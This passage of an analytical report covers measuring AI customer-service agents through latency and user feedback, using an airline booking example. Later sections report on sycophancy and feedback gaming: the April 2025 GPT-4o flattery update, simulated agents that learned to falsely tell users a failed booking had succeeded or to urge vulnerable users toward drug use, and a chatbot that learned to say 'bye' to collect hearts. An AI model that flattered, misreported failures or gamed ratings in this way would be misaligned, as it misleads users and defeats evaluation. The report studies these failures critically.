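The figure of 1.3 is an average over a curve that is mostly flat. Across the fastest 80% of conversations, where typical waits ran from 10 to 40 seconds, the follow-up rate varied by less than half a point. In the slowest 10%, where the median wait was 111 seconds, the rate was 3.6 points lower than in the fastest 10%. On this site, cutting a wait from 40 seconds to 20 might therefore barely raise the follow-up rate, while cutting one from two minutes to one could raise it by about 3.5 points.

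To check whether slowness itself was responsible, the researchers used how slow each model was for other visitors on the same day. If a model was slow for everyone else, its provider was probably busy, and a visitor's wait had little to do with their question. The estimated loss was about 1.4 points per doubling of the wait, close to the simpler estimate, but with a range from almost zero to 2.7. Under a more cautious calculation of the error, the range includes zero. Typical congestion lengthened response times by only about 10%, so the effect of a full doubling is an extrapolation. The method also assumes that a busy provider affects visitors only through the wait, but an overloaded server could slow the rest of the page too, and models wrote slightly less reasoning on congested days.

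A second test comes from WildChat, a collection of conversations from a free website where people used ChatGPT for any purpose and didn't rate it. Slower replies again made users less likely to continue, by roughly one percentage point per doubling of response time, from a base of 39%. But most of the drop came between the fastest tenth of replies and the next fastest. The congestion estimate also came mainly from the old GPT-3.5 models, and for the GPT-4 generation it was indistinguishable from zero. Slower replies reduced continuation on both sites, but the waits that mattered most were different, so a team can't take a threshold from either.

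A follow-up question also may not be a good sign. Passengers who don't reply may already have what they need, so the airline would have to check the completion rate before treating their silence as a bad result.

### Laboratory studies of delay

A laboratory experiment from April 2026 suggests that people rate answers higher when they wait longer for them. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) had 240 people in the United States use GPT-4o for writing or advice tasks. Each person was assigned one delay before the first text appeared, either 2, 9 or 20 seconds, and the text then streamed at a fixed speed. On a seven-point scale, people rated the answers' thoughtfulness at 5.76 after 2 seconds, 6.09 after 9 and 6.11 after 20. The 2-second group also rated usefulness lower than the 9-second group did, at 6.19 against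 6.44.

The delay did not change people's behavior. They sent as many prompts and copied as many answers whether they waited 2 seconds or 20. Of the seven ratings, only thoughtfulness and usefulness varied with the delay, and the usefulness result would not be statistically significant after the standard correction for testing seven ratings at once. Among the 140 people who noticed a delay, 31% took it as a sign that the AI was thinking. A few in the 20-second group wondered whether their internet connection had failed.

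*Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti et al., 2025) found the opposite with speech. In virtual reality, 54 people ran errands such as returning a shirt or checking into a hotel, and talked with nine characters that answered after 1.5, 4.0 or 6.5 seconds. When nothing filled the silence, people found the slowest characters less competent and less engaging than the fastest, and were less willing to talk with them again. The least favourite character was one with the longest delay for 61% of people, compared with 33% expected by chance. The paper recommends keeping delays below 4 seconds. That is a reasonable rule of thumb, but the experiment tested too few delays to locate a threshold.

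The studies differ in enough ways to explain why waiting helped in one and hurt in another:

| Study | What changed | Medium and task | What each person could compare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, replays | The whole answer appeared at once | Text, mostly short repeated prompts | Two answers side by side |
| Chen and colleagues, congestion | The whole answer took longer to arrive | Text, visitors' own questions | Two answers side by side |
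| Tan and colleagues | The first word came later, at normal speed after that | Text, writing and advice | One delay only |
| Maslych and colleagues | Silence before the agent spoke | Speech, everyday errands | All three delays |

The medium probably matters most. In conversation people usually answer each other within a second, and several seconds of silence suggest that something is wrong. Chat users don't have that expectation, and they can reread the task or look elsewhere while they wait. The task matters too, because a pause seems natural before career advice and odd before "Your room is ready." Being able to compare speeds could also contribute, since Maslych's participants met quick and slow characters within minutes of each other, while Tan's had no faster version to compare.

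The airline's chat resembles Tan's experiment only in medium and Maslych's only in task, so neither result transfers directly. Participants in both experiments had no flight to catch, and a passenger at a departure gate may well be less patient than they were.

### Voice agents

On the phone, an agent can also respond too fast. If it starts talking while the caller is pausing between the letters of a booking code, it has interrupted the caller, but the low latency will be counted as a success.

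*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon et al., 2026) scores turn-taking as a whole. For ordinary turns, a program scores how quickly the agent replies. If the agent interrupts the caller, the program measures how long the two voices overlap and how fast the agent recovers. If the caller interrupts, it measures how soon the agent stops talking. Turns in which the agent uses a tool get a more lenient time limit, which is sensible but could reward an agent for making a tool call it doesn't need.

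One study tested 12 voice systems on 213 scenarios, including airline customer service. Each conversation received separate pass-or-fail grades for accuracy and experience. Accuracy covers task completion, faithfulness to the rules and correct pronunciation of details such as codes. Experience covers turn-taking, brevity and progress. No system passed both in more than half of its conversations.

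The conflict between accuracy and experience was strongest in systems that chain separate models for transcription, language and speech. The three most accurate of these took more than 5 seconds on average to respond when they used a tool. Two others stayed below 2.7 seconds and gave a better experience, but were less accurate. The most accurate system overall, built on GPT-5.4, passed 50% of conversations on accuracy and under 1% on experience. GPT-Realtime-1.5, which takes in and produces speech directly, passed 47% on accuracy and 57% on experience.

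Those experience scores depend heavily on the pass threshold. A conversation needed at least 0.8 out of 1 for turn-taking, and the chained systems averaged 0.28 to 0.58, so most of their conversations failed regardless of how well they did on other measures. The callers were also simulated and couldn't get annoyed. The benchmark is good evidence that greater accuracy takes more time in these systems, but weak evidence of how much longer a real caller would wait for it.

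Latency figures for voice are also hard to compare between studies. Maslych and colleagues measured the time from when the person pressed a button to end their turn until the character spoke. In *Thinking While Speaking*, Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues (2025) measure from the end of transcription until the first phrase enters the queue for speech, which leaves out the user's wait for transcription and for the queued phrase to be spoken.

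### How latency gets gamed

The easiest way to reduce time to first text is to send a filler message sooner. Suppose the airline's agent now says "I can help with your booking" after 4 seconds and gives the fare after 20. If the team changes the prompt so that "Let me check that" appears after half a second, time to first text falls by 3.5 seconds, but the fare still arrives after 20 seconds.

| Measure | Before | After |
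|---|---|---|
| Time to first text | 4 s | 0.5 s |
| Time to first useful content | 20 s | 20 s |
| Time to the complete answer | 24 s | 24 s |
| Longest gap without new text | 16 s | 19.5 s |

Time to first text would improve by 88%, although the passenger gets the fare no sooner and looks at an unchanged screen for longer. If the agent adds "Looking at your booking now" at one second, the gaps between messages are 0.5, 0.5 and 19 seconds, so the median gap is 0.5 seconds. If the software restarts the clock with every user message and the passenger types "ok thanks" after 5 seconds, the log will show useful content after 15 seconds instead of 20.

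Filler still has some value because it shows people that the agent received their request. In Maslych's experiment, characters that said "Hmm, let's see..." with a thinking gesture seemed quicker at the two longer delays, even though participants were rating how soon the characters began "responding meaningfully". Loading icons and sounds had no significant effect. But spoken filler didn't significantly improve how competent or engaging people found the characters.

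Filler can also be wrong, as when a message begins with "Sure, that's no problem" and ends in a refusal. Srinivas and colleagues have a small model respond immediately while a larger one generates the answer. In an 18-person study, users found the combination more responsive than a large model alone and liked it about as well overall. But in a set of longer, task-based conversations, an automatic check found that 14 to 19% of the filler phrases from several of the small models contradicted the information that followed.

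Splitting an answer into several messages lowers the average response time per message. If an agent sends a 20-second answer as four messages at 5-second intervals, the average wait for each message falls to 5 seconds, but the last part still arrives at 20 seconds. Splitting may help if the early parts are useful on their own. Otherwise, the passenger just gets four notifications instead of one.

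Shorter answers take less time to complete because models write at a roughly steady speed. In WildChat, replies twice as long took about 50% longer. This is partly why the airline's short version will look faster, which helps the passenger if they didn't need the missing words. If those words were the baggage rules, the passenger will ask about them, and the time to a finished task will include that extra turn.

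Skipped checks are the most harmful shortcut because the passenger can't see them. An agent that doesn't look up the fare rules replies sooner and sounds just as confident. Suppose the lookup takes 3 seconds, and without it 2% of passengers get a wrong fare and spend ten minutes on the phone to sort it out. Skipping the lookup saves each passenger 3 seconds but adds an average of 12 seconds on the phone, and the latency log records only the saving. Reasoning is another kind of check that a model can skip. In *Don't Wait to Reply* (2026), two models in simulated medical consultations became more accurate as they reasoned for longer and reached their best results after about 4 seconds per turn, so a 2-second target would have made them worse.

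One honest way to deliver useful content sooner is to put the answer before the explanation, for example "Yes, you can move to Friday for $90", followed by the conditions. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) tested this order on models that don't reason before they write, and the answer arrived within 0.07 seconds of the time it took without any explanation. When an agent has to look things up before it replies, this order saves only reading time, but it has no drawback.

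Wei and colleagues trained models to release part of an answer as soon as their reasoning supported it. On mathematics problems, the smaller of two models cut the average stretch of hidden reasoning between visible updates from 21,316 tokens to 8,519, and its accuracy was 80.0%, compared with 73.8% for a version trained to reason first and then answer. The larger model's average fell only from 16,709 to 13,829, and it lost about a percentage point of accuracy. Even in the smaller model, the visible text as a whole appeared only about a sixth earlier, so users would have got more frequent updates without getting the full answer much sooner. The researchers measured delay in tokens and didn't test whether users noticed the difference.

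### When to set a limit and when to set a target

When a team is choosing between prompts, it is usually better to set a limit on latency than to reward every second saved. The easiest way for a prompt to save time is to make the agent do less, so a team that rewards every second saved will keep finding prompts that make the agent do less. With a limit, a version gets no credit for being faster than required. If both are within the limit, an agent that takes 12 seconds has no advantage over one that takes 15 because it checks the fare.

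The airline could apply the limit to the 95th percentile of time to first useful content, because filler can't lower that figure and it reflects slow conversations. It should base the limit on the wait at which passengers start to leave in its own logs, with separate limits for simple questions and for changes that need several tools. Another limit, on the time to finish a task, would catch answers that arrive quickly but take several rounds to become clear.

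Latency is a good target when the agent's words and actions stay the same. Faster servers, two lookups run at once, or a shorter queue at the model provider all save time without making the service worse for the passenger. Latency is also a reasonable target for a phone agent whose callers sit through 5 seconds of silence, provided the team counts interruptions too. Once waits are short enough that passengers no longer leave or complain, the team can go back to treating latency as a limit.

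This evidence doesn't support adding a delay to make the agent seem more thoughtful. Longer waits brought no detectable increase in votes on compar:IA, and Tan and colleagues warn that an artificial pause can mislead people about how much work went into an answer. For example, a passenger might trust a fare because it took 9 seconds to appear, even though the delay doesn't show whether the agent checked it.

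## Reading explicit feedback from users who choose to give it

Ratings record how a conversation seemed to the user, which server logs can't show. But few users leave them, and those who do may not be typical. Ratings may also be higher when a passenger trusts a fare because it took longer to appear.

### Thumbs, stars, surveys and comments

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons usually sit under each message, so a click refers to one reply but doesn't explain why the passenger liked or disliked it. A star rating usually covers the whole conversation and shows degrees of satisfaction, although equally satisfied passengers may give different ratings. Survey questions can cover specifics, such as whether the agent understood the request, but if the survey appears at the end of the chat, passengers who have already given up won't see it. Written comments can reveal problems the team hadn't thought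 to ask about, but someone has to read and sort them.

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of conversations between 372 Google developers and the company's internal coding assistant. The developers gave a thumbs up or down on about 200 of 36,000 turns (0.6%) and in 2% of conversations. At 2%, the airline would get ratings for about 20 of every 1,000 chats.

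Feedback that people write in the chat itself is also uncommon by some counts. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a collection of about a million ChatGPT conversations, of which just under 4% contained such feedback, much of it as brief as "wrong".

### Why good feedback is hard to give

To find out why people give so little useful feedback, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 users of AI assistants in a study published in February 2026. Eleven regularly used assistants for complex work such as coding and research, and five did not. The researchers identified four barriers:

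- Common ground: the assistant loses track of the goal, and the user starts again or does the work alone instead of explaining what went wrong.
- Verifiability: checking an answer takes too long, so users skip it. One participant described "more of a gut check".
- Communication: users can tell that something is wrong but can't put it into words.
- Informativeness: users write too little for the assistant to act on, such as "try again".

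Some of the less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback. Others gave up on the task, so some of the worst conversations may have no rating.

The researchers then had 20 people complete two writing tasks, one with ChatGPT and one with a version that had extra feedback tools. For example, users could comment on a highlighted passage or open a panel where the model asked what they meant. The share of feedback messages that said specifically what to change rose from 66% to 91%, and the share that referred to the user's goal rose from 32% to 58%. The clarity of the messages didn't improve significantly. People wrote more than twice as much per message, and nine of the 20 felt the burden of giving the right feedback was still on them.

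Participants spent at least 20 minutes on each task, and few passengers would put that much effort into a booking chat. But after each change, the airline's chat window could list the date, flight, fare and baggage, and passengers could tap whichever is wrong instead of describing the problem.

### When unhappy users respond more often

Selection bias arises when the people who give feedback differ from those who don't. Suppose the airline's agent handles 10,000 conversations and 83% of them are satisfactory. Of the 8,300 satisfied passengers, 0.5% leave a rating, which gives about 42 positive ratings. Of the 1,700 dissatisfied passengers, 5% leave one, which gives 85 negative ratings, so only about 33% of the ratings are positive.

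The team then adds a pop-up that asks for a rating whenever a passenger writes "thanks". Now 1.5% of satisfied passengers respond, and dissatisfied passengers respond at the same rate as before. The team gets about 125 positive ratings and 85 negative ones, so the positive share rises to 59% even though the agent hasn't changed.

In general, if *q* is the share of satisfied users and dissatisfied users are *r* times as likely to respond, the positive share of the ratings is:

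*p* = *q* / (*q* + *r* × (1 − *q*))

The pop-up reduced *r* from 10 to about 3.3. As long as *r* is the same for both of the airline's versions, the one that satisfies more passengers will have the higher expected positive share. But the difference in positive share may not match the difference in satisfaction. With *r* at 10, an improvement in satisfaction from 83% to 86% raises the positive share from 33% to 38%.

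The agent's messages can change *r*, for example if one version ends with "Happy to help! Please rate this chat." So the airline should ask for ratings outside the agent's messages, in the same way and at the same point for both versions. It should also report negative ratings per 10,000 conversations. That number is 85 both before and after the pop-up, but it would fall if the team made the thumbs-down button harder to find.

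### Correcting for who responds

Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, propose a statistical correction, published in May 2026. It starts with three steps:

1. Group conversations by topic. Software converts each request into a list of numbers that is similar for requests with similar meanings, then groups the requests that lie close together.
2. Estimate quality within each group from its ratings. The model pulls the estimates for groups with very few ratings towards the overall average.
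3. Reweight by traffic. Multiply each group's estimate by its share of all conversations, rated or not, and add the results.

Suppose refunds make up 20% of the airline's chats but 60% of its ratings, and 20% of those ratings are positive. Date changes make up the rest of the chats and ratings, and 70% of their ratings are positive. Overall, 40% of the ratings are positive. Weighting each topic by its share of chats instead gives 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 70%, or 60%.

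This removes the excess weight of refunds, but it doesn't help if, among passengers with the same kind of request, the unhappy ones respond more. For each group, the team can observe only how many people responded and how many of them were positive. Those two numbers aren't enough to determine the quality of the service, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. A good agent with many silent, satisfied users can produce the same ratings as a poor agent whose users all respond equally often.

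Morandi and Viswanathan therefore add prior knowledge about response rates to their model. It assumes that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and dissatisfied users about 2.5 times as often, and it allows a fairly wide range around both figures.

The test used a public collection of AI answers that GPT-4 had scored. A high score counted as a satisfied user, which made 62.5% of the answers satisfactory. A program simulated the feedback by deciding which of these "users" would respond, and it varied how strongly dissatisfaction increased the response rate. The table gives each estimate's error in percentage points.

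| Highest response ratio, dissatisfied to satisfied | Plain average | Grouping and reweighting | Grouping, reweighting and prior response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 2.5 | 0.8 | 12.5 |
| 3 to 1 | 18.0 | 13.0 | 4.4 |
| 10 to 1 | 36.3 | 26.1 | 7.7 |
| 30 to 1 | 43.0 | 32.8 | 12.9 |

The full method's error is 4 to 13 points. The paper's summary lists the plain average's error as 25 to 43 points, but the detailed results include errors as low as 2.5 points. When satisfied and dissatisfied users respond equally often, the full method does worse than the plain average because it corrects for a difference in response rates that doesn't exist.

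The simulation also favoured the method. The assumed 7% matches the average response rate the researchers gave satisfied users, and the simulated users rated 7 to 22% of conversations, far more than Google's developers did. Even so, at a ratio of up to 10 to 1, the method could only place the true quality between 38% and 72%, a range too wide for choosing between two prompts.

Morandi and Viswanathan suggest that a team estimate the response rates for its own product from the feedback dashboard, by assuming that about half of all conversations are satisfactory. The ratio *r* is then the number of negative ratings divided by the number of positive ones. In the airline example, this gives an *r* of 2 instead of the true 10, and the formula then estimates quality at 50% instead of 83%. The formula will give 50% for any set of ratings, because *r* was calculated by assuming 50%. The wide ranges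 in the full model allow for some error, but they don't supply the missing response rates.

The paper cites a live system where the ratings suggested 34% quality and the true quality was 83%. These figures come from an earlier filing that Morandi co-wrote, not from the new test. That filing's core method was grouping and reweighting without prior response rates, which was off by 26 points in the simulation at 10 to 1, so the 83% is weak evidence of how far ratings can be from the truth.

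For the airline, reading 200 randomly chosen conversations would probably work better. If 83% were satisfactory, the margin of error would be about five points, and the result wouldn't depend on who had clicked. But reviewers can't know how each passenger felt, so the team would still want some evidence from passengers.

### Inferring dissatisfaction from the next message

People who don't click a feedback button may still show what they think in their next message. Nam and colleagues had a language model label the sentiment of every message that followed one of the assistant's replies. It labelled about 7% of all turns negative and 1% positive, which together is more than 13 times as many turns as users rated with the thumbs buttons. When two of the researchers labelled a sample by hand, their labels matched the model's for 75% of all messages and 85% of negative ones.

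Pasted error messages caused false alarms until the researchers removed them from the text. The airline would have the same problem with passengers who paste "PAYMENT DECLINED" into the chat.

Those hand labels show what a message expresses, which may differ from what its writer felt. *Beyond Fluent Responses* (Saito, Numaya and colleagues, November 2026) used labels from the users themselves. It reports results for 824 English messages to ChatGPT, 17.8% of which followed a reply the user had marked as dissatisfying. It scores methods by precision, the share of flagged messages that did follow such a reply, averaged over stricter and looser thresholds. The best method reached about 33%, GPT-5.1 without training for this task reached 26%, and flagging messages at random would give 17.8%.

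The best method, a small trained model, reached 33% with the user's next message and 32% with only ChatGPT's reply, so the next message added very little. The dataset is small, and messages from the same conversation could appear in both the training and test data, so even 33% may be too high.

The task is hard because users' messages don't always match how they marked the replies. One user asked for "10 more" unusual uses for a brick and then wrote "5 more", even though they had marked the ten as dissatisfying. A Japanese user told ChatGPT that it had the wrong television programme but hadn't marked the reply as dissatisfying. Comparing a message with the user's previous one helped some methods in English but gave little or no benefit in Polish, Spanish and Japanese, though those samples were much smaller.

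Automatic detection can also miss feedback that people recognise. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, labelled 109 conversations by hand, counting corrections, rephrased requests and requests for missing details as feedback. More than half of the users' later messages contained feedback, most of it negative. The share was high partly because the definition was broad and partly because many of the conversations came from a set already known to contain feedback. GPT-4o-mini found only 36% of the feedback, and was right about 61% of the messages it flagged. That model is old and small, so current ones may well do better when the complaint is in the text.

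Inferred feedback has its own selection bias. About a third of the conversations at Google contained only one message from the developer, so there was no later message to infer feedback from. A passenger who closes the window in anger leaves no later message either. Longer conversations also give people more chances to complain.

This matters when the airline compares its two versions, because the long version gets an extra reply from most passengers. Some of those replies will be corrections such as "No, the other Friday." A sentiment program may count that as a complaint, even though the confirmation worked as intended. The team should therefore count corrections made before a booking changes separately from complaints made afterwards.

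### What complaints add to a judge's score

Complaints can still give a team information that a judge model misses. Liu and colleagues had mixed results when they used the content of complaints to improve a model's answers. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend replied in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026) that such feedback does help, but that judge models often fail to notice the improvement.

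Researchers planted errors in answers to 500 difficult questions, such as a reversed condition or a missing safety detail, and had two models revise the answers with and without a complaint about the error. The larger model fixed 96% of the errors with the complaint and 86% without it, while the smaller model fixed 78% and 43%. In cases where only the revision made with the complaint fixed the error, a stronger judge model preferred the corrected answer 81% of the time for the smaller model, but only 55% of the time for the larger one.

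The complaints in that test came from the model that had planted the errors, so they were better informed than many real complaints. On real conversations, the larger model resolved 89% of the problems when given the users' complaints and 70% without the complaints. But the automatic check used to produce those figures agreed poorly with human judgments on the real conversations (Cohen's kappa of 0.24), so the result with planted errors is more reliable.

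Many real complaints also reflect one person's wishes. Don-Yehiya and colleagues used a model to classify whether each complaint should apply to everyone who asked the same question, and only 47.9% met that test. If someone asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, the first recipe wasn't necessarily bad. For the airline, one complaint about a wrong baggage rule is enough reason to check it, but one complaint that a message was too long is little evidence of what other passengers want.

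### What a user can and cannot judge

Users are the best source on whether a message felt polite, whether it answered what they meant, and how much work the conversation took. But their standards differ. Wang and colleagues compared automatic scores with the ratings that 90 people gave to 6,474 replies. Scores from general-purpose judge models had correlations of only 0.13 to 0.21 with people's ratings. An evaluator that also had a summary of each person's past ratings reached 0.36, and simply reusing the same person's earlier scores reached 0.33.

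A rating therefore depends partly on who gives it. If the short version serves more frequent flyers, and they are harder to please, its ratings will be lower for reasons unrelated to its messages. Assigning passengers to versions at random is the simplest way to guard against this.

Users are often poor judges of accuracy. Nam and colleagues warn that a developer may be annoyed by a correct answer they don't understand, or pleased with one that is subtly wrong. Developers can at least run the code to check it, but a passenger can't see the airline's database and may not suspect that a departure time is wrong or that the agent has left out a failure.

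Users can give higher approval to conversations that may be bad for them. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations with Claude for signs that the assistant might distort a person's view of reality, their values or their actions. Severe cases were rare, but users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for such distortion. The study was observational and its automatic grader was noisy, so the size of the effect is uncertain. This is still a reason not to treat approval as evidence that advice was sound, and it is a greater concern if developers train an agent on that approval.

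For a booking chat, the airline could divide the questions like this:

| Question | Can the passenger tell when the chat ends? | Better evidence, if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Was the tone right? | Yes | None needed |
| Did it take too much effort? | Yes | Time and number of messages, for comparison |
| Did the agent understand the request? | Usually, if it reports exactly what it did | The passenger's own words and the booking |
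| Is the booking correct? | Only by checking it | The booking database |
| Were the fare and baggage rules correct? | Rarely | The fare data and the airline's policy |
| Did a tool fail without the agent mentioning it? | No | The record of tool calls |

The first three questions suit a short survey at the end of the chat. A second survey after the flight could ask whether the booking was what the passenger wanted. Fewer people will probably answer it, but they will know how the booking turned out.

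The airline can also match each rating with the booking record. A thumbs-down on a correct booking may mean the passenger disliked the agent's tone, the effort involved, or a rule. A booking with the wrong date that got a thumbs-up is more urgent, because the airline may still have time to fix it before the flight.

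## What happens when an agent is trained or selected on user feedback

A thumbs-up on a wrong booking does no harm if the airline only reads it, but it becomes a risk if the airline trains its agent to get more thumbs-ups or keeps whichever prompt gets the most. Either can make the agent sycophantic, meaning that it tells users what pleases them at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

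The best-known case involves GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT in early 2025, when about 500 million people used the service each week. OpenAI began releasing an update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) cites a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet". The model replied, "That's incredibly powerful." By Sunday OpenAI could see there was a problem. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

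OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2, 2025) explains how the update came to be released. In OpenAI's reinforcement learning, several reward signals rate each response, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to the model's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

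The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but they were more concerned about tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk before but had no release test for it. The company gave the users' reactions more weight than the testers' doubts, and later called that the wrong decision. In a blog post about the report, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) described this decision as the biggest mistake.

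OpenAI's A/B tests also use thumbs ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. OpenAI had therefore both trained and judged the model partly on users' approval. Such a test can show that the training worked, but not whether approval was the right goal.

OpenAI established what it had changed, what its tests had shown and why it released the model, but its explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" was that the changes may have caused the problem in combination, and it believed they had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI doesn't mention retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have been the direct test.

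It is also unclear how new the use of thumbs ratings was. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the incident, OpenAI listed them among the signals it already used to teach its models, and blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Its later account calls them an additional reward signal, and Willison was surprised that OpenAI hadn't used them this way before. Both accounts can be true if OpenAI had previously used the ratings in some other form, but then outsiders can't tell how large the change was.

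After the incident, OpenAI decided that problems such as deception, unreliability or a flawed personality could block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process, planned a trial phase for volunteers, and promised to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations.

### How approval can reverse a choice

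Suppose a passenger misses a flight, and the ticket is non-refundable. An honest reply explains this and offers a new booking for $90. A misleading reply sympathises and tells the passenger that a claim has a good chance of success. A judge gives the honest reply 8 out of 10 for quality and the misleading one 5. Passengers' approval, on the same scale, is 4 for the honest reply and 8 for the misleading one. The reward used in training is:

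reward = quality + *w* × approval

| Reward | Honest reply | Misleading reply |
|---|---|---|
| Quality only (*w* = 0) | 8 | 5 |
| *w* = 0.5 | 10 | 9 |
| *w* = 1 | 12 | 13 |

The preference reverses when *w* passes 0.75, the gap in quality (3) divided by the gap in approval (4). If the judge's quality scores had differed by only half a point, a weight just above 0.125 would have been enough. A small weight on approval can therefore change many close decisions without affecting the obvious ones.

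In the same example, two changes could each pass a separate test and still be harmful together. Suppose another new signal adds 2 points to the misleading reply because that reply agrees with something the passenger said earlier. With that signal alone, the honest reply still wins by 8 to 7. If approval is also given a weight of 0.5, the honest reply loses by 10 to 11.

A team that only edits prompts faces a similar risk if it selects them by ratings. Suppose a tool fails in 5% of the airline's chats. Of the passengers who rate these chats, 20% give a thumbs-up if the agent admits the failure and 70% if it announces success. If passengers are equally likely to leave a rating whichever message they get, a prompt that makes the agent always announce success will have an approval rate 2.5 percentage points higher than an otherwise identical honest prompt. That could be enough for the team to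 choose it.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, tested this kind of training on real users of Meta's chatbot. Users could react to a message with a heart, and did so for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, and used its predictions as a reward. They compared three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight given to hearts, with helpfulness fixed at 0.7 and safety at 0.3. They assigned users to the versions at random, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

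| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts from users | Baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Automatic helpfulness score | Baseline | −4% | −16% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

People often use a heart to close a conversation, and messages with "bye" in the training data were twice as likely as average to get one. The chatbot learned to say goodbye more often. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's messages were unclear. Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a question as the baseline did.

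The highest weight added only about 28 hearts per 100,000 messages, from about 100 to 128, while the number of messages containing "bye" rose from 720 to 2,800. The paper's introduction describes a 28% increase in hearts "while maintaining helpfulness and safety", but its results show that both scores fell. The smaller gain of 9.7% is also uncertain, with a range of roughly 1 to 19%. That range is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats prompts as independent, though one person may send many.

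Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained directly to earn hearts, the average score from the model that predicted hearts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Hearts also increased when the researchers trained the chatbot on these predictions. But hearts were an unreliable sign of a useful conversation. The predictor also tended to give low scores to justified refusals and was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

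### False booking confirmations

An older simulation shows how an agent can learn to lie for approval. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues repeatedly trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model, on ratings from simulated users. In one setting, simulated users asked the agent to book something, such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error they couldn't see. They tended to react badly when the agent mentioned it.

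Within a few rounds of training, the agent began telling users that the booking had succeeded. In other conversations, it carried on as if it had never tried to book, or it cast doubt on the trip, for example by asking whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

The model could also learn to single out particular users. In conversations resembling therapy, simulated users whose background descriptions suggested they were gullible or dependent approved when the model encouraged harmful behaviour such as drug use, while the others rated it more sensibly. Even when only 2% of users were in the first group, the model learned to encourage them and still gave everyone else appropriate advice. A team that checked a random sample of 100 conversations would expect to find about two harmful ones.

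Language models played all the users, and the researchers deliberately chose settings where they expected trouble. They acknowledge that one of their four settings was unrealistic. Their results therefore show what behavior training can produce when ratings reward it, but not how often real users' ratings would reward it. They found similar problems with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters, which is small compared with current agents. The booking case is the most plausible of the four because even careful passengers can't see a failed tool call.

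### What flattering answers do to people

Flattery is a more serious fault if it influences people than if they enjoy it and then ignore it. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested its effects in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the most realistic experiment, 800 people each discussed a conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of GPT-4o for eight rounds. According to the 2025 preprint, one version was told to treat the person's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other was told to treat them as the opposite.

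On seven-point scales, people who talked with the affirming version rated themselves 1.04 points more in the right than the other group did, and were 0.49 points less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated the AI's answers 9% higher, trusted it 8 to 9% more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again for similar questions.

The comparison somewhat exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the other AI condemned people instead of being neutral, and some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of being condemned. In the three-week study by Ibrahim and colleagues, however, people also found an affirming AI more helpful than a neutral one. The comparison also used real conflicts in which nobody established who had been right, so some of the added confidence may have been justified. The other two experiments used disputes adapted from Reddit,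 where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The effects on judgment were larger in those experiments, but participants only imagined being involved.

Making an agent sound less friendly would probably not solve the problem. Cheng and colleagues found that whether the AI's tone was warm or machine-like made no significant difference to how right people felt or how willing they were to make amends. If the airline's agent wrongly agrees that a fee is a mistake, a flat tone won't prevent the misunderstanding. People also described the affirming AI as objective or fair about as often as the condemning one, so a survey question about honesty might not distinguish the two.

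### How users rated potentially harmful conversations

*Who's in Charge?* uses ratings from ordinary use that cover more than 500,000 Claude conversations from late 2024 to late 2025. Potentially harmful conversations received above-average approval, whether the risk was that Claude would distort someone's beliefs, make moral judgments for them, or take over personal decisions.

When the harm seemed to have actually happened, conversations in which people had adopted a false belief also got above-average ratings, but those in which people had acted on Claude's suggestions against their own values were rated well below average. Some had sent a partner or relative a message Claude wrote and immediately regretted it. The low ratings partly reflect the selection method, because the researchers identified such cases largely by expressions of regret. Even so, the pattern suggests that people give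 lower ratings when they notice harm and may rate a harmful conversation highly when they don't.

These comparisons can't show that the risky behaviour caused the higher ratings. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more careful answer. People who discuss their relationships with an AI may be more generous raters than people who ask it to fix code, although the same pattern appeared within each subject area. The model that classified the conversations came within one level of human labels more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels.

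### Why developers still need users' ratings

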